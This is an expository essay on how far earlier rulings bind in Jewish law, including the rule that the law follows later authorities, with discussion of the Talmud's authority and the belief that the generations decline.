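# How far past rulings bind in Jewish law, and the rule that the law follows later authorities

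## The sources, courts and periods of Jewish law

Jewish law, in Hebrew halakhah, is the legal system that Jews trace to the Torah, the five books of Moses, and that rabbis have developed ever since. It governs prayer, food and the Sabbath, as well as marriage, contracts, property and injuries. Rabbis argue all of these from the same texts and with the same methods. They still decide new cases, so they constantly have to settle how far earlier rabbis' rulings bind them.

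In Israel, where rabbinical courts have jurisdiction over Jewish marriage and divorce, the rabbinate does not give deaf couples who do not speak the marriage contract (ketubah) that hearing couples get, the Israeli rabbi Benny Lau wrote in *Marriage in Sign Language* (2014). The reason is an old classification, described in *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person who Cannot Speak*, a lecture from Yeshivat Chovevei Torah, an Orthodox rabbinical school in New York. Traditional law held that a deaf person who could not speak lacked legal understanding, and classed such a person with minors and the insane. He was not obligated to keep the commandments and did not count toward the quorum of ten for public prayer. He could marry only under an arrangement the rabbis had created, which lacked the force of a marriage under the Torah itself. Lau called the couples' position outrageous, since they "function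 as equals among equals everywhere else".

A rabbi who agrees with Lau must consider three principles that point in different directions. The first is deference to the earlier sages. He cannot easily argue that they overlooked something, because the Talmud, the record of rabbinic debate from late antiquity, contains opinions more favorable to the deaf, and the law went against them, as the school's companion lecture, *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person Who Cannot Speak Intelligibly*, explains. The second is hilkheta ke-batrai, Aramaic for "the law follows the later ones", a rule under which the more recent authority prevails in some disputes. The third is a Talmudic maxim that a judge has only what his own eyes see, and here he may see an educated adult who understands perfectly well what a marriage is.

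Twentieth-century rabbis differed on whether the old rulings about deaf people still applied. Sefaria's *The Status of the Deaf in Jewish Law*, a collection of texts from an online Jewish library, presents two of their views. Isaac Herzog (1888–1959), a chief rabbi of Israel, thought the old rulings concerned deaf people without schooling, and that modern education was a "full remedy" for the condition the sages had in mind. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach (1910–1995) found it extremely hard to decide a matter on which the great authorities had already written at length, but also very hard to exclude deaf people from the commandments. In February 1977, according to the encyclopedia entry *Deaf Mute*, a Tel Aviv rabbinical court refused by two votes to one to accept a deaf woman as a convert, relying on the letter of the old law. On appeal, Ovadia Yosef, then the Sephardi chief rabbi, submitted a ruling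 in favor of counting deaf people in the prayer quorum.

Herzog's argument keeps the ancient ruling in force but narrows the group of people it covers. Whether a rabbi needs that kind of argument or may simply disagree with his predecessors depends on the kind of rule, who made it and when.

### Torah-level and rabbinic law

Jewish law divides its rules into two ranks. Torah-level law (de-oraita) comes from Scripture or its interpretation. Rabbinic law (de-rabbanan) was made by the rabbis on their own authority. In cases of doubt, a judge leans toward strictness if the rule that may apply is Torah-level and toward leniency if it is rabbinic.

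Sefaria's *The Minyan / Who Can Be Counted in a Minyan?* reports that a few later authorities count a deaf man toward the ten needed for a prayer quorum, because the quorum is only a rabbinic requirement and one may therefore rely on the lenient opinions. They still see some doubt, so in such a quorum it is better for the prayer leader not to repeat the central prayer aloud. Some authorities think that his blessings come close to being in vain when fewer than nine people can answer them.

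The distinction between Torah law and rabbinic law mattered far more in 1947, when Moshe Feinstein, who became the most influential Orthodox authority in the United States, had to decide whether women whose husbands had vanished into the Nazi death camps could remarry. If a husband turned out to be alive, the second marriage was adultery, and its children could marry almost no other Jew. The obvious precedent did not help, because under the Talmud a man lost at sea does not count as dead without independent corroboration. Kurtz (2026), in *Unpacking the Iggerot*, a column on Feinstein's collected rulings, reconstructs his reasoning. Feinstein argued that Torah law does presume the lost man dead, and that the sages added the demand for corroboration. They had imposed it on individual cases and not on whole communities struck by catastrophe, so the women could remarry. For colleagues who rejected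 this distinction, he had fallback arguments, including that international mail now existed and a living husband would have written. But his main argument depends on what the rabbis meant to impose, so it works only for rabbinic rules.

Rules stated outright in the Pentateuch are Torah-level, and rules the rabbis openly enacted are rabbinic. Rules that the rabbis derived from a verse by interpretation are harder to classify. According to the encyclopedia article *Mishpat Ivri* ("Jewish law", in the narrower sense of its civil and criminal parts), Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, counted such a rule as Torah-level only if the derivation matched a tradition from Moses and the Talmud expressly gave the rule that rank. Nachmanides, in the thirteenth century, presumed that derived rules are Torah-level unless the Talmud cites the verse only as support for a rabbinic rule. Most scholars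 followed Nachmanides. A rule's age does not determine its rank, since a rabbinic rule may be very ancient and a Torah-level one may rest on a later reading.

Rabbinic rules are also binding, and the sages sometimes protected them more strictly than the Torah's. For example, two parties may generally contract out of a Torah-level rule about money, but they may not agree on a ketubah payment smaller than the sum the sages fixed.

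### Interpretation, decree and custom

Rules of Jewish law differ in how they came into being as well as in rank. *Mishpat Ivri* lists six sources that can give a rule its force. One, the tradition received from Moses, is fixed by nature. The other five are interpretation, legislation, custom, the decided case and plain legal reasoning. Scholars have used all five both to answer new questions and to change existing law. Three of them matter most to whether old rulings still bind.

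Interpretation means deriving a rule from an authoritative text. The sages learned that "a person's agent is as himself" from passages about the Passover sacrifice and the produce that farmers set aside for priests. They then applied the principle to marriage, divorce and the collection of debts.

A decree is new legislation, either a prohibition (gezerah) or a positive enactment (takkanah). Around the year 1000, Rabbenu Gershom, a leading rabbi in the Rhineland, banned polygamy and forbade a man to divorce his wife against her will. Torah-level law permits both, and Gershom added his prohibitions to it without reinterpreting the Torah.

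Custom (minhag) binds because a community has kept it. If merchants habitually close sales in a certain way, for example, that way can become legally effective. Custom can override the written rule in civil matters, but not in ritual law.

The conditions for changing a rule depend on which of these origins it has. Later judges may read a text differently from their predecessors if they have the standing and the proofs. A court that wants to set aside an earlier court's decree must normally exceed it in wisdom and standing, which is much harder. Custom depends on the community that keeps it. A single old ruling can also combine different kinds of rule. In the case of the deaf couple, the classification of deaf people is a judgment about who has legal understanding, while the substitute marriage is an enactment. Herzog's argument concerns only the classification. If he was right, nobody has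 to repeal the enactment, because it was never meant for educated deaf people.

### The Sanhedrin and the end of ordination

Jewish law once had a court that could end such arguments. Deuteronomy 17:8–13 directs anyone with a case too hard for the local judges to take it to the priests and "the judge that shall be in those days" at the place God will choose, and to do as they instruct. The rabbis read this as giving authority to the Sanhedrin, the high court of 71 judges in Jerusalem.

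The Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE, describes the procedure, and a chapter in Ben-Menahem, Edrei and Hecht's *Windows onto Jewish Legal Culture* discusses this account. A scholar who disagreed with his colleagues went with them to a court at the entrance to the Temple Mount, where each side stated its view. If the judges had a tradition on the point, they gave it. If not, the parties went on to a court at the entrance to the Temple courtyard and then, if necessary, to the high court in the Hall of Hewn Stone. If the scholar lost, he could go home and keep teaching that the court was wrong. He became a "rebellious elder", liable to death, only if he ruled that people should act on his view. According to one early tradition, the judges could forgive him, as if he had merely insulted them. Other sages refused to allow this, "so that controversy would not proliferate among Israel".

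After the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, the central court continued at Jabneh, near the coast. Its judges needed ordination (semikhah), which only an ordained scholar could confer, and only in the Land of Israel. Tradition traces this chain of ordination back to Moses. The chain broke in late antiquity, probably in the fourth or fifth century, so no new judges could be ordained. In 1538 Jacob Berab, a rabbi in Safed, tried to restart it with the consent of the scholars around him, but the chief rabbinic authority in Jerusalem objected and the attempt failed. The ordination rabbis receive today certifies learning and does not continue the ancient chain.

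No court since then has had the authority to settle a question for all Jews. The Babylonian academies came close for several centuries, because most communities treated their decisions as fully binding. From the middle of the eleventh century, each region relied on its own teachers, and local custom and legislation multiplied. Mark Washofsky's essay in Jacob and Zemer's *Re-examining progressive halakhah* quotes scholars who hold that one rabbinical court's decision does not bind another.

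In practice, a ruling still needs the support of other rabbis. Feinstein made his 1947 decision conditional on his colleagues' agreement, which was out of character for so independent a man. Kurtz suggests several reasons, including his relative youth as an authority and the terrible consequences of a mistake. Kurtz also suggests that fewer men would have been willing to marry a woman if only one rabbi recognized her freedom to remarry.

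### The periods

Jewish lawyers sort past authorities into periods, and an authority's period has legal effect. For instance, an Amora could not contradict a Tanna. The dates below are approximate.

| Period | Dates | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Tannaim | 1st century to 220 CE | The sages of the Mishnah, which Judah ha-Nasi compiled |
| Amoraim | 220 to 500 | The sages whose discussions make up the Jerusalem and Babylonian Talmuds |
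| Geonim | 6th to 11th century | The heads of the Babylonian academies at Sura and Pumbedita |
| Rishonim | 11th to 15th century | Medieval authorities such as Rashi, Maimonides, Nachmanides and Asher ben Jehiel |
| Acharonim | 16th century to the present | Authorities from Joseph Caro and Moses Isserles onward |

The boundaries between these periods are not exact. Between the Amoraim and the Geonim, historians usually place the Savoraim, who finished editing the Babylonian Talmud and worked until the end of the sixth century or the middle of the seventh. Caro and Isserles fall on the boundary between Rishonim and Acharonim. These two names can also be confusing, because they are ordinary words for "early ones" and "later ones". The Israeli jurist Menachem Elon notes in Jewish Virtual Library's *Authority, Rabbinical* that writers also applied them to scholars who lived long before the eleventh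 century, so a Talmudic remark about the rishonim does not refer to the medieval scholars.

The most important division between periods comes after the Amoraim, because later authorities treat the Babylonian Talmud as closed and binding. The ranking of later periods is less rigid. The Rishonim deferred to the Geonim and the Acharonim to the Rishonim, but the rule that the law follows later authorities also developed after the Talmud.

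### Codes, responsa and decisors

Most of the rulings that later rabbis argue over come from two kinds of writing. One is the code, which states the law arranged by subject. The most important codes are Maimonides' Mishneh Torah, Jacob ben Asher's Tur, and Caro's sixteenth-century Shulchan Arukh, to which Isserles added notes on the practice of central and eastern European Jews.

A responsum is a scholar's written answer to a question, often from a local judge with a case he could not resolve. *Mishpat Ivri* puts the number of surviving responsa at about 300,000 and describes them as the case law of the Jewish legal system. Their subjects have changed over time. Of the roughly 1,050 responsa by Asher ben Jehiel, who worked in Germany and Spain around 1300, only a fifth concern ritual, while some 170 deal with family law and more than 600 with civil, criminal and public matters. European states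 began to abolish the Jewish courts' jurisdiction in the late eighteenth century, and since then the great majority of responsa have concerned ritual and family questions.

A scholar who answers questions of Jewish law is called a decisor (posek). His authority comes from his learning and its recognition by other rabbis and their communities, not from an office. Feinstein described the role in a responsum of July 1934, when he was the 39-year-old rabbi of Luban in Soviet Belorussia. A colleague had asked how anyone could act on his novel arguments against the Acharonim. He replied, as translated in The Jewish Star's *The Posek*, that a decisor who finds a law in an earlier book must still work it through for himself before declaring it, and that with sound proofs he may contradict the Acharonim and even some of the Rishonim. But Feinstein added that a decisor must not be arrogant, should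 agree with his predecessors where he can, and must work within the framework of the accepted authorities on the Shulchan Arukh.

Orthodox Jews hold that past rulings bind unless the law's own rules allow a departure. Conservative Jews also regard the law as binding but revise it more readily. For example, their law committee approved Barmash's *The Status of the Ḥeresh and of Sign Language* (2011) by sixteen votes to none. Reform Jews mostly consult past rulings for guidance and leave the decision to the individual.

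## Why the Babylonian Talmud binds everyone after it

In his code (Laws of Rebels 2:1), Maimonides discusses a Sanhedrin, or high court, that derived a law from Scripture by one of the accepted methods and decided a case accordingly. A later Sanhedrin that sees reason to read the text differently may overturn the ruling and judge as it sees fit. His proof is Deuteronomy 17:9, which sends people to the judge "who will be in that age" (Sefaria's translation). He concludes that people have to obey only the court of their own generation. David ibn Zimra, a sixteenth-century commentator, thought this held even if the later court was the lesser one.

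Maimonides is much stricter about decrees, which only a greater court can repeal. In his lecture *Autonomy*, Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes on the philosophy of Jewish law, suggests that this is because a judge who repeals a decree sets his own authority against that of the people who made it, while a judge who reinterprets a verse disagrees with his predecessors about what the Torah means.

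Under this rule, the Amoraim should have been free to overturn the Tannaim's interpretations, but they almost never claimed that freedom. For example, Rav Chisda taught that someone who recites the Shema prayer after its proper hour must leave out one of its blessings. The Talmud refutes him with a baraita, a teaching of the Tannaim from outside the Mishnah, under which the latecomer says the blessings too. *The Plain Meaning of the Mishna and Its Interpretation in the Gemara* (Bazak, 2023) counts hundreds of such refutations. An Amora could avoid refutation only by reconciling the source with his view or by finding another Tanna who agreed with him (Steinsaltz Center, 2017). The best-known exception is Rav, a first-generation Amora whom the Talmud treats as a Tanna for this purpose. Later rabbis in turn treat the Talmud as beyond dispute. Why did the freedom to reinterpret stop at the Mishnah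 and again at the Talmud?

### Maimonides' reasons

Maimonides discusses the Talmud's authority in the introduction to his code, which Sefaria's *Starting in the middle* reproduces. He writes that after Rav Ashi's court compiled the Talmud, the Jews scattered further, armies made the roads unsafe, and fewer people came to study. Courts still issued decrees, but only for their own regions, and the Sanhedrin had ceased to exist many years earlier. Nobody could therefore force one country to adopt another's customs.

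He applies the same reasoning to the Geonim. If a Gaon explained the law one way and a later court finds that the Talmud means something else, people should follow whichever view is more reasonable, whether earlier or later.

Everything in the Babylonian Talmud, by contrast, binds all Jews. Maimonides says this is because all Israel agreed to it, because all or most of the sages of Israel made its rulings and decrees, and because those sages had received the tradition passed down from person to person since Moses.

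Consent can bind people even to a mistaken ruling, whereas an unbroken tradition is a reason to think that the rulings are correct. But tradition cannot cover the whole Talmud, since the sages worked out much of the law themselves. Maimonides insists in his commentary on the Mishnah (also on Sefaria) that prophecy does not help in deriving law, and that Ravina and Rav Ashi researched and reasoned just as Joshua and Phinehas had. He does not explain which of his reasons for the Talmud's authority would be enough alone, and later scholars have built quite different theories on them.

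### Caro's agreement not to dispute

Joseph Caro asked in the Kesef Mishneh, his commentary on Maimonides' code, why Amoraim could not dispute Tannaim if a later court may overturn an earlier one. He answered tentatively ("It may be suggested") that from the day the Mishnah was closed, later generations accepted that they would not dispute the earlier ones, and that they did the same when the Talmud was closed.

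Caro thought Maimonides had learned his general rule from the sages' practice, in which later Tannaim disputed earlier Tannaim and later Amoraim disputed earlier Amoraim. On his account, later authorities are normally free to disagree with earlier ones, and the two closings are exceptions that people created by agreement.

Nobody has found a record of either agreement. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century scholar, complained that neither Talmud contains a hint of one. The historian Shlomo Zalman Havlin found no report of any meeting or decision about closing the two works. Bazak, who cites both men, still thinks some such decision must explain the Talmud's method of argument. The evidence for it is therefore the behavior of the Amoraim, who were less submissive than they first appear.

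When an Amora could not accept a mishnah, he often used a device called an ukimta, which kept the mishnah true by confining it to an unusual case. For example, one mishnah exempts two people who collide in the street from liability, even if one was running and the other walking. The Talmud reads it as a case of running at twilight on Friday, just before the Sabbath. On any other day, the runner may then be liable, as a different Tanna had held.

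This had limits. In another mishnah, a poor man stands outside a house and the householder stands inside. If the poor man reaches in on the Sabbath and puts an object into the householder's hand, the poor man is liable for carrying it from one domain to another. The Amoraim assumed that the object had to come to rest on a surface four handbreadths square, which a hand is not. Rabbi Abahu proposed that the receiving hand was so close to the ground that it counted as the ground. But both men in the mishnah are standing, so the explanations offered were that the receiver was bending down, in a pit, or a dwarf. Rava objected: "Does the Tanna trouble to inform us of all these?!"

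Bazak concludes that the agreement stopped an Amora from calling a Tannaitic source wrong, but still let him rule differently in most cases. He quotes Shlomo Fischer, a twentieth-century Jerusalem rabbi, who said more bluntly that the Amoraim knew they were right and offered forced readings only because they were banned from disagreeing openly.

The medieval authorities Nachmanides and Jonah of Gerona also based the limit on texts rather than people. They held that an Amora could not contradict a mishnah or a baraita, but could contradict a saying merely reported in a Tanna's name. Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk went further, according to a text in *The Halakhic Process* (Ziring 2021), a collection of sources for a class. He told a student that an Amora had always had the authority to dispute a Tanna. In his view, when the Talmud cites a Tanna against an Amora, the assumption is that the Amora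 did not know the source and would have given way if he had. If the Amora knew it and disagreed anyway, the law might follow him. If Soloveitchik was right, Caro's first agreement may never have been needed, since ordinary deference would explain the same behavior.

### "The end of instruction"

One line in the Talmud looks like a formal closing. It describes Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi and Rabbi Nathan as the end of the Mishnah, and Rav Ashi and Ravina as "the end of hora'ah", or instruction (Bava Metzia 86a). Triebitz writes in *The Redaction of the Talmud* that it is not at all clear what hora'ah means here. The parallel with the Mishnah suggests that Rav Ashi and Ravina were the last of the Amoraim.

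Isserles ruled that a judge may dispute even the Geonim, but not anything explicit in the Talmud. The Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian scholar of the eighteenth century, based this rule on the line about Rav Ashi and Ravina. He wrote that nobody may add to the Talmud or take away from it, so certainly nobody may argue with it.

According to The Jewish Link, Moshe Soloveitchik attributed the date in this line to the end of oral transmission. Until Ravina and Rav Ashi, rabbis had passed on the Oral Torah by word of mouth, which gave them the standing to take definitive positions on it. Their successors worked from a written text and could still disagree with one another, but they could not reject the Talmud's accepted conclusions.

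Moses Samuel Glasner, a Hungarian rabbi of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, also attributed the Talmud's binding authority to writing, but he regarded the result as a loss. In a passage that Ziring includes, he argued that the Torah's interpretation was originally oral so that the sages of each generation could reinterpret it as conditions changed. Judah ha-Nasi's generation allowed it to be written down because they feared that the Jews would otherwise forget it. Writing was meant to stop later generations from disputing what earlier ones had recorded. Glasner expected the old freedom to return when the Temple is rebuilt and the law becomes oral again.

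An account that bases the Talmud's authority on Rav Ashi and Ravina must also explain the parts they did not write. Joshua Waxman, a computer scientist who studies the Talmud's scholars, lists several in The Jewish Link's *Arguing With the Gemara* (Gemara is another name for the Talmud's discussions). Medieval commentators knew that a long passage near the start of tractate Bava Metzia came from Yehudai Gaon, who lived in the eighth century. In Rosh Hashanah 29b, an anonymous voice proves a point by citing Rav Ashi, which would be odd if Rav Ashi were speaking. Some manuscripts name "Ashi", without the title "Rav", as the end of instruction, and some scholars identify him as a later sage.

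Rashi once ruled against an explicit conclusion of the Talmud. The Talmud permits dry bamboo as a roasting skewer on a festival and forbids moist bamboo. Rashi thought this conclusion came from students of Rav, who followed a strict view that the law elsewhere rejects, and he permitted both. Asher ben Jehiel objected that Rav Ashi would not have recorded a conclusion that was not the law. Other Talmudic passages supported Rashi, so he was choosing between parts of the Talmud rather than rejecting it.

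If the Talmud's authority comes from Rav Ashi and Ravina personally, a judge may disagree with Yehudai Gaon's additions just as he may disagree with any other Gaon. If its authority comes from acceptance, the additions are probably binding, because communities accepted the text with the additions already in it.

### A last assembly or superior sages

Elchanan Wasserman (1874–1941), a Lithuanian rabbi, tried to show that the closing was more like a court's decision. He argued that all or most of the sages gathered to close the Mishnah, and that such a gathering has the authority of the Sanhedrin. Only another body with that authority can dispute its work. The Amoraim had no such body until the sages gathered again to close the Talmud, when they could have overturned even the Mishnah. No such gathering has taken place since.

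This fits Maimonides' rule, because only a later Sanhedrin is free to reinterpret, not every later judge. It also fits an account in Ziring's collection that Rav Ashi found favor with the Persian king and gathered the sages of all lands. But, as Havlin objects, no early source reports these assemblies. The Babylonian sages, living outside the Land of Israel, also lacked ordination. And much of the Talmud consists of individual opinions and unresolved disputes, which one would not expect from a court that had voted.

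Avraham Yeshayahu Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, objected on different grounds. He wrote that on Wasserman's theory, a Tanna differs from an Amora only because the sages happened to meet in the Tanna's time. He thought the real difference was in understanding. In his view, the generation after the Mishnah saw that its own understanding had diminished and knew that it could not reach a truth every Tanna had missed. The Amoraim therefore accepted the Mishnah because they were convinced it was right, not out of courtesy to the Tannaim.

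The Hazon Ish's account depends on the belief that earlier sages were greater, which does not easily explain where the boundary falls. Fischer pointed out that a late Amora may dispute an Amora from many generations before him, but not a Tanna from only one generation before him. A gradual decline would not produce that pattern. The Hazon Ish had a partial answer, that everything that was going to be revealed had been revealed by the end of the Mishnah. But then the boundary comes from the end of revelation, and the decline explains only part of it. His reading is also hard to reconcile with Caro, who started from the fact that later sages did dispute earlier ones.

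A stronger version of the superiority theory appears in *Kuntres ha-Sefeikot*, a treatise on doubtful cases translated in Daas Torah's *Psak is different for post-Talmudic authorites who lack ruach hakodesh* (2010). The treatise holds that the Tannaim and Amoraim had ruach hakodesh (the holy spirit), so nobody can refute one of them with decisive proofs. This is hard to reconcile with Maimonides' remark that prophecy does not help in deriving law, or with the Talmud itself, where Amoraim constantly refute one another.

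Perhaps none of these theories alone fully justifies the sages' authority as Jews have traditionally understood it. Michael Berger reaches that conclusion in his book on rabbinic authority after examining the main types of theory, according to Open Library's summary.

### Formal authority and the authority of expertise

The theories disagree about what should happen if the Talmud made a mistake. Abraham's distinction between formal authority and the authority of expertise, in *Topics in Halakhic Thought*, is useful here. Formal authority comes from a person's or institution's position, and it binds even when the ruling is wrong. If the Sanhedrin forbids a certain kind of sorting on the Sabbath, a scholar who thinks it is permitted must still refrain. The authority of expertise is like a doctor's. It makes sense for a patient to follow the doctor's advice because the doctor probably knows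 better, but a patient who refuses has broken no rule. If he has good reason to be sure the advice is wrong, he should not follow it.

The Hazon Ish's theory gives the Talmud an extreme form of the authority of expertise. If the Amoraim deferred because the truth was with the Tannaim, then proof that a Tanna was mistaken should in principle free them to disagree with him. *Kuntres ha-Sefeikot* avoids this conclusion by ruling out such proofs. Caro's theory does not need to rule them out, because people can agree to follow a book that contains mistakes.

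Abraham sides with Caro. He thinks formal authority can come from above or from below. The Torah gives the Sanhedrin authority from above by commanding people not to deviate from what the judges say (Deuteronomy 17:11). In a passage quoted in Sefaria's *Rabbinic Authority*, Maimonides says that obeying that court fulfills a positive commandment and disobeying it violates a prohibition. Most authorities apply the command only to the Sanhedrin, so no rabbi today can invoke it.

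Authority from below comes from the people who submit to it. A community that appoints a rabbi can let him decide only what happens in the synagogue, or also what its members eat at home. Within the agreed area, members must follow him even when they think he is wrong. Abraham sees the Talmud as something like a local rabbi for the entire Jewish people.

He denies that any later work has this status. A scholar needs a good reason to depart from the Shulchan Arukh, but its commentators disagree with it, which they would probably not have done if everyone had accepted it as binding.

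### Whether acceptance can bind

The acceptance theory explains why the Talmud would bind even if it were mistaken, but it requires that Jews actually accepted the Talmud. Maimonides wrote that all Israel agreed to it. Posen Library's *Early Medieval Law and Religious Observance* describes a slower process, in which rabbinic tradition became more or less universal between the sixth and eleventh centuries. The Geonim extended their influence from Baghdad, the capital of an empire that had brought many Jewish communities under one government. Around 800, Pirqoi ben Baboi, a Babylonian scholar, was still writing to persuade Jews in North Africa to give up Palestinian practices for Babylonian ones.

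The Karaites, Jews who rejected the rabbis' oral tradition, never agreed to be bound by the Talmud. In *The Authority to Disagree with the Talmud*, an online exchange, a reader raised this with Abraham and claimed that Karaites had once made up about 40 percent of Jews. Abraham replied that acceptance by a majority is enough, and that the relevant public is the sages committed to Jewish law and its oral tradition. In a lecture, he compares this to a game, whose rules only the players can change.

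That second reply comes close to making the theory true by definition, because it counts only people who accept the rabbinic tradition, and they would be expected to accept the Talmud. The theory still gives a rabbi a reason to follow the Talmud, since he already accepts that tradition, but it gives a Karaite very little reason to do so. Abraham also grants that the Talmud would not, in principle, bind a Jewish community it never reached, though he leaves open whether the majority's acceptance might cover such a community.

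It is also unclear why an agreement from some 1,500 years ago should bind people born today. Abraham answers that the obligation falls on the Jewish people as a whole, and on individuals because they belong to it. A law passed by Israel's parliament likewise binds citizens born long afterward, until someone changes it. He also thinks no formal signing was needed because, as in social contract theories, people who live as though they had agreed have in effect agreed.

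His questioner argued that someone whose ancestors adopted the Amish way of life may surely leave it. Abraham replied that the Amish made a promise only to one another, but the Jews made a covenant with God. The questioner pointed out that the covenant with God was made at Sinai, whereas the Jews accepted the Talmud among themselves. Abraham thought God might be a party to that agreement too, but conceded that someone who rejects this reasoning will probably not feel bound.

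Jewish law does not treat inherited practice as automatically binding either. Another questioner cited *Zikhron Yosef*, a collection of responsa, which holds that a son need not keep his father's extra stringency if he never kept it as an adult. Abraham considered this irrelevant because customs and vows get their force from the legal system, which itself gets its force from public acceptance. The rules about customs and vows therefore cannot settle whether acceptance binds.

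If a past generation could accept the Talmud, a later one might be able to withdraw. In *Authority and Change in Halakha, Lesson 8*, Abraham considers two accounts of that acceptance. It may have worked like the restoration of ordination, which Maimonides believed the sages of the Land of Israel could bring about by agreeing to it. In that case, it created an authority from above, and the public could no longer take it back. Or it may have been simply a collective commitment, in which case Abraham cannot see what made that generation holier than a present one that unanimously wanted to withdraw. He finds the second account more plausible and admits that he cannot fully explain how it works. The question is theoretical for now, since the people he counts as the public show no wish to withdraw.

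Acceptance also has what Abraham considers a logical limit. A court can order someone to act against his own judgment, but it cannot order him to believe something he thinks is false; at most he can say the words. Formal authority therefore applies to what people must do, not to questions of fact, so it does not cover the Talmud's statements about medicine and nature.

Abraham also argues that laws based on a factual error are void, and he uses this to explain why Maimonides left some Talmudic rules out of his code. His questioner objected that anyone who thinks he has found an error could then disagree with the Talmud. Abraham replied that this is so in a case of error.

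## The belief that each generation is lesser than the one before

The Hazon Ish thought the Amoraim deferred to the Tannaim because they knew that their own understanding had diminished. His theory draws on a much older belief, yeridat ha-dorot ("the decline of the generations"). As a legal argument, it holds that later scholars may not contradict earlier ones because the earlier sages surpassed them in ability, piety or closeness to the revelation at Sinai. That superiority does not by itself justify the rule, since a lesser scholar can still be right on a particular point. Some rabbis who spoke very humbly about their predecessors overruled them anyway.

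### The Talmudic texts

Rabbi Zera gave the best-known statement of the belief, in the name of Rava bar Zimuna (Shabbat 112b). He said that if the earlier sages were angels, we are human beings, and if they were human beings, we are donkeys. He added that he meant ordinary donkeys, not the remarkable ones that belonged to two holy men.

Yohanan, a third-century Amora, compared the sages' minds to openings of different sizes (Eruvin 53a). The early sages' minds were as wide as the door of the Temple's entrance hall, the later sages' were as wide as the door of the sanctuary, and "ours" are like the eye of a fine needle. The Talmud names Akiva as the early sage and Elazar ben Shammua as the later one. Another version, which Brand includes in *From Broad Doorways to Needle's Eye*, names Elazar as the early sage and Oshaia as the later one. Yohanan recalls in the same chapter of *Eruvin* that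 he studied under Oshaia, so in this version the drop from a doorway to a needle's eye took place between a teacher and his own student.

Three later Amoraim added complaints about their own time. Abaye said that learning a tradition was as hard as driving a peg into a wall. Rava said that his contemporaries could get only as far into an argument as a finger into wax, and Rav Ashi said that they forgot as easily as a finger goes into a pit. None of them concluded that he had to agree with his predecessors, and later Amoraim often disputed earlier ones.

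The sages discussed authority more directly in Rosh Hashanah 25b (Sefaria translation). They matched three minor leaders from the Book of Judges with three great ones. Gideon in his generation is like Moses in his, Samson is like Aaron, and "Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his generation". Jephthah had vowed to sacrifice whatever came out of his door to meet him, and his daughter came out. One midrash blames the disaster on his ignorance of the law. Even such a man, once appointed over the community, has the standing of the greatest leaders. The sages also cited Deuteronomy's instruction to go to the judge "who shall be in those days", and asked whether anyone could go to a judge who was not alive in his own days. They then quoted Ecclesiastes 7:10, which warns against asking why the former days were better.

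The sages meant that a person who needs a ruling must accept one from the leaders of his own time, not that Jephthah was as wise as Samuel. This is compatible with a belief in decline, and Rashi found decline in the verse from Ecclesiastes itself. In his view, the question is unwise because the answer is obvious: earlier generations were more righteous, so their days were better.

The passage concerns whom people must obey and does not address whether Jephthah could have overturned Samuel's rulings, so medieval scholars used it on both sides. Asher ben Jehiel cited it to defend dissent from earlier authorities, while other Rishonim took it as proof that such dissent is forbidden, as Grossman notes in *Begging to Differ* (2023).

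### What is supposed to have declined

The belief that intellect declines with each generation has awkward counterexamples. In a 1993 article reprinted by The Jewish Link, Shnayer Leiman asks whether anyone could seriously call Maimonides' code inferior to the codes of the Geonim, or think the Vilna Gaon less learned than the generation before him. Some rabbis answered that piety declines while intellect advances. But Leiman says Jewish teaching ties the two closely together, so these rabbis still had to explain how one could rise as the other fell.

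A decline in piety is also a weaker reason for legal deference. A more righteous man is not necessarily a better judge of a contract, unless God protects the righteous from mistakes. According to Abraham, most Orthodox rabbis believe something like this, and would say they defer because of the earlier authorities' immense wisdom and divine inspiration, and perhaps because providence kept those authorities from error.

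In *Lomdut and Psak*, J. David Bleich, an American authority on Jewish law, describes a related belief, held by many renowned scholars, that providence guided the Jewish people in choosing which rulings to accept. But this belief protects accepted rulings whatever their age. In the eighteenth century, Jonathan Eybeschutz applied it to Caro and Isserles, who had lived only two centuries earlier. It can therefore support a later ruling over an earlier one if the later one became accepted.

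Another possibility is that the tradition itself has become less accurate. A contributor to The Avodah Mailing List (1999), an online discussion of Jewish thought, argued that each generation adds some error in passing the tradition on, and that thousands of years of debate have made it harder to tell what the original law was. This is plausible for rules that the sages received by word of mouth, but much less so for rules they worked out by argument, because a later scholar can read the same sources and check the reasoning. It also gives little reason to expect much further loss of accuracy once the tradition is in writing.

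Michael Abraham thinks the decline is in legal intuition. In his lecture *The Path of Halacha*, he borrows a comparison from the mathematician Moshe Koppel between a native speaker of a language and an adult who learns it in a class. The native speaker may not know any rules of grammar but almost always speaks correctly. The student knows the rules, but they are only an approximation, and when he corrects people in the street he is usually wrong. Abraham thinks the early sages had a direct sense of what the Torah requires, and that scholars replaced it with definitions and rules as it faded. For example, people used to test whether something was hot enough to matter under the Sabbath laws by seeing whether a hand recoiled from it. A modern handbook gives a threshold of 45 degrees Celsius.

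Abraham believes that intelligence has risen over the generations. But in his view, if Moses had permitted something that Akiva Eger, a brilliant analyst of the early nineteenth century, had forbidden, Moses would be right even though Eger was cleverer. Abraham cites a yeshiva saying about Asher ben Jehiel: one can argue with him when he offers a proof, but there is no point in trying when he writes only "it seems to me".

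This account explains some things that a decline of intellect cannot. A language barely changes in one generation, so a student may well know better than his teacher. Scholars draw a line between periods only when they look back and feel that they no longer share their predecessors' language. Rav had sat in Judah ha-Nasi's court and knew how the Tannaim thought, so he could still argue with them.

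But the comparison assumes that Jewish law is a language fixed at Sinai. Ordinary languages change, and people who grow up with the modern form are not speaking the old one badly. Native speakers also rarely disagree about basic sentences, whereas the Rishonim disagreed constantly. Abraham's own example is a dispute between Maimonides and Solomon ibn Adret of Barcelona over whether the duty to be strict in Torah-level doubts is itself Torah-level or rabbinic. At most one of them had the right intuition. If a later scholar must treat every proof against an early ruling as one more exception to the rules, it is hard to see what could show that the ruling was a mistake.

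### Maimonides on ancients and moderns

Menachem Kellner, a historian of Jewish philosophy, argues in *Maimonides on the Decline of the Generations* (1996) that Maimonides, the most important medieval codifier, did not believe in the decline. In Kellner's reading, Maimonides thought that the rabbis of the Talmud and the scholars of his own day were equal in ability and essential human characteristics, but not in legal authority. Maimonides could therefore treat the Talmud as binding in law and still inquire freely into science and philosophy.

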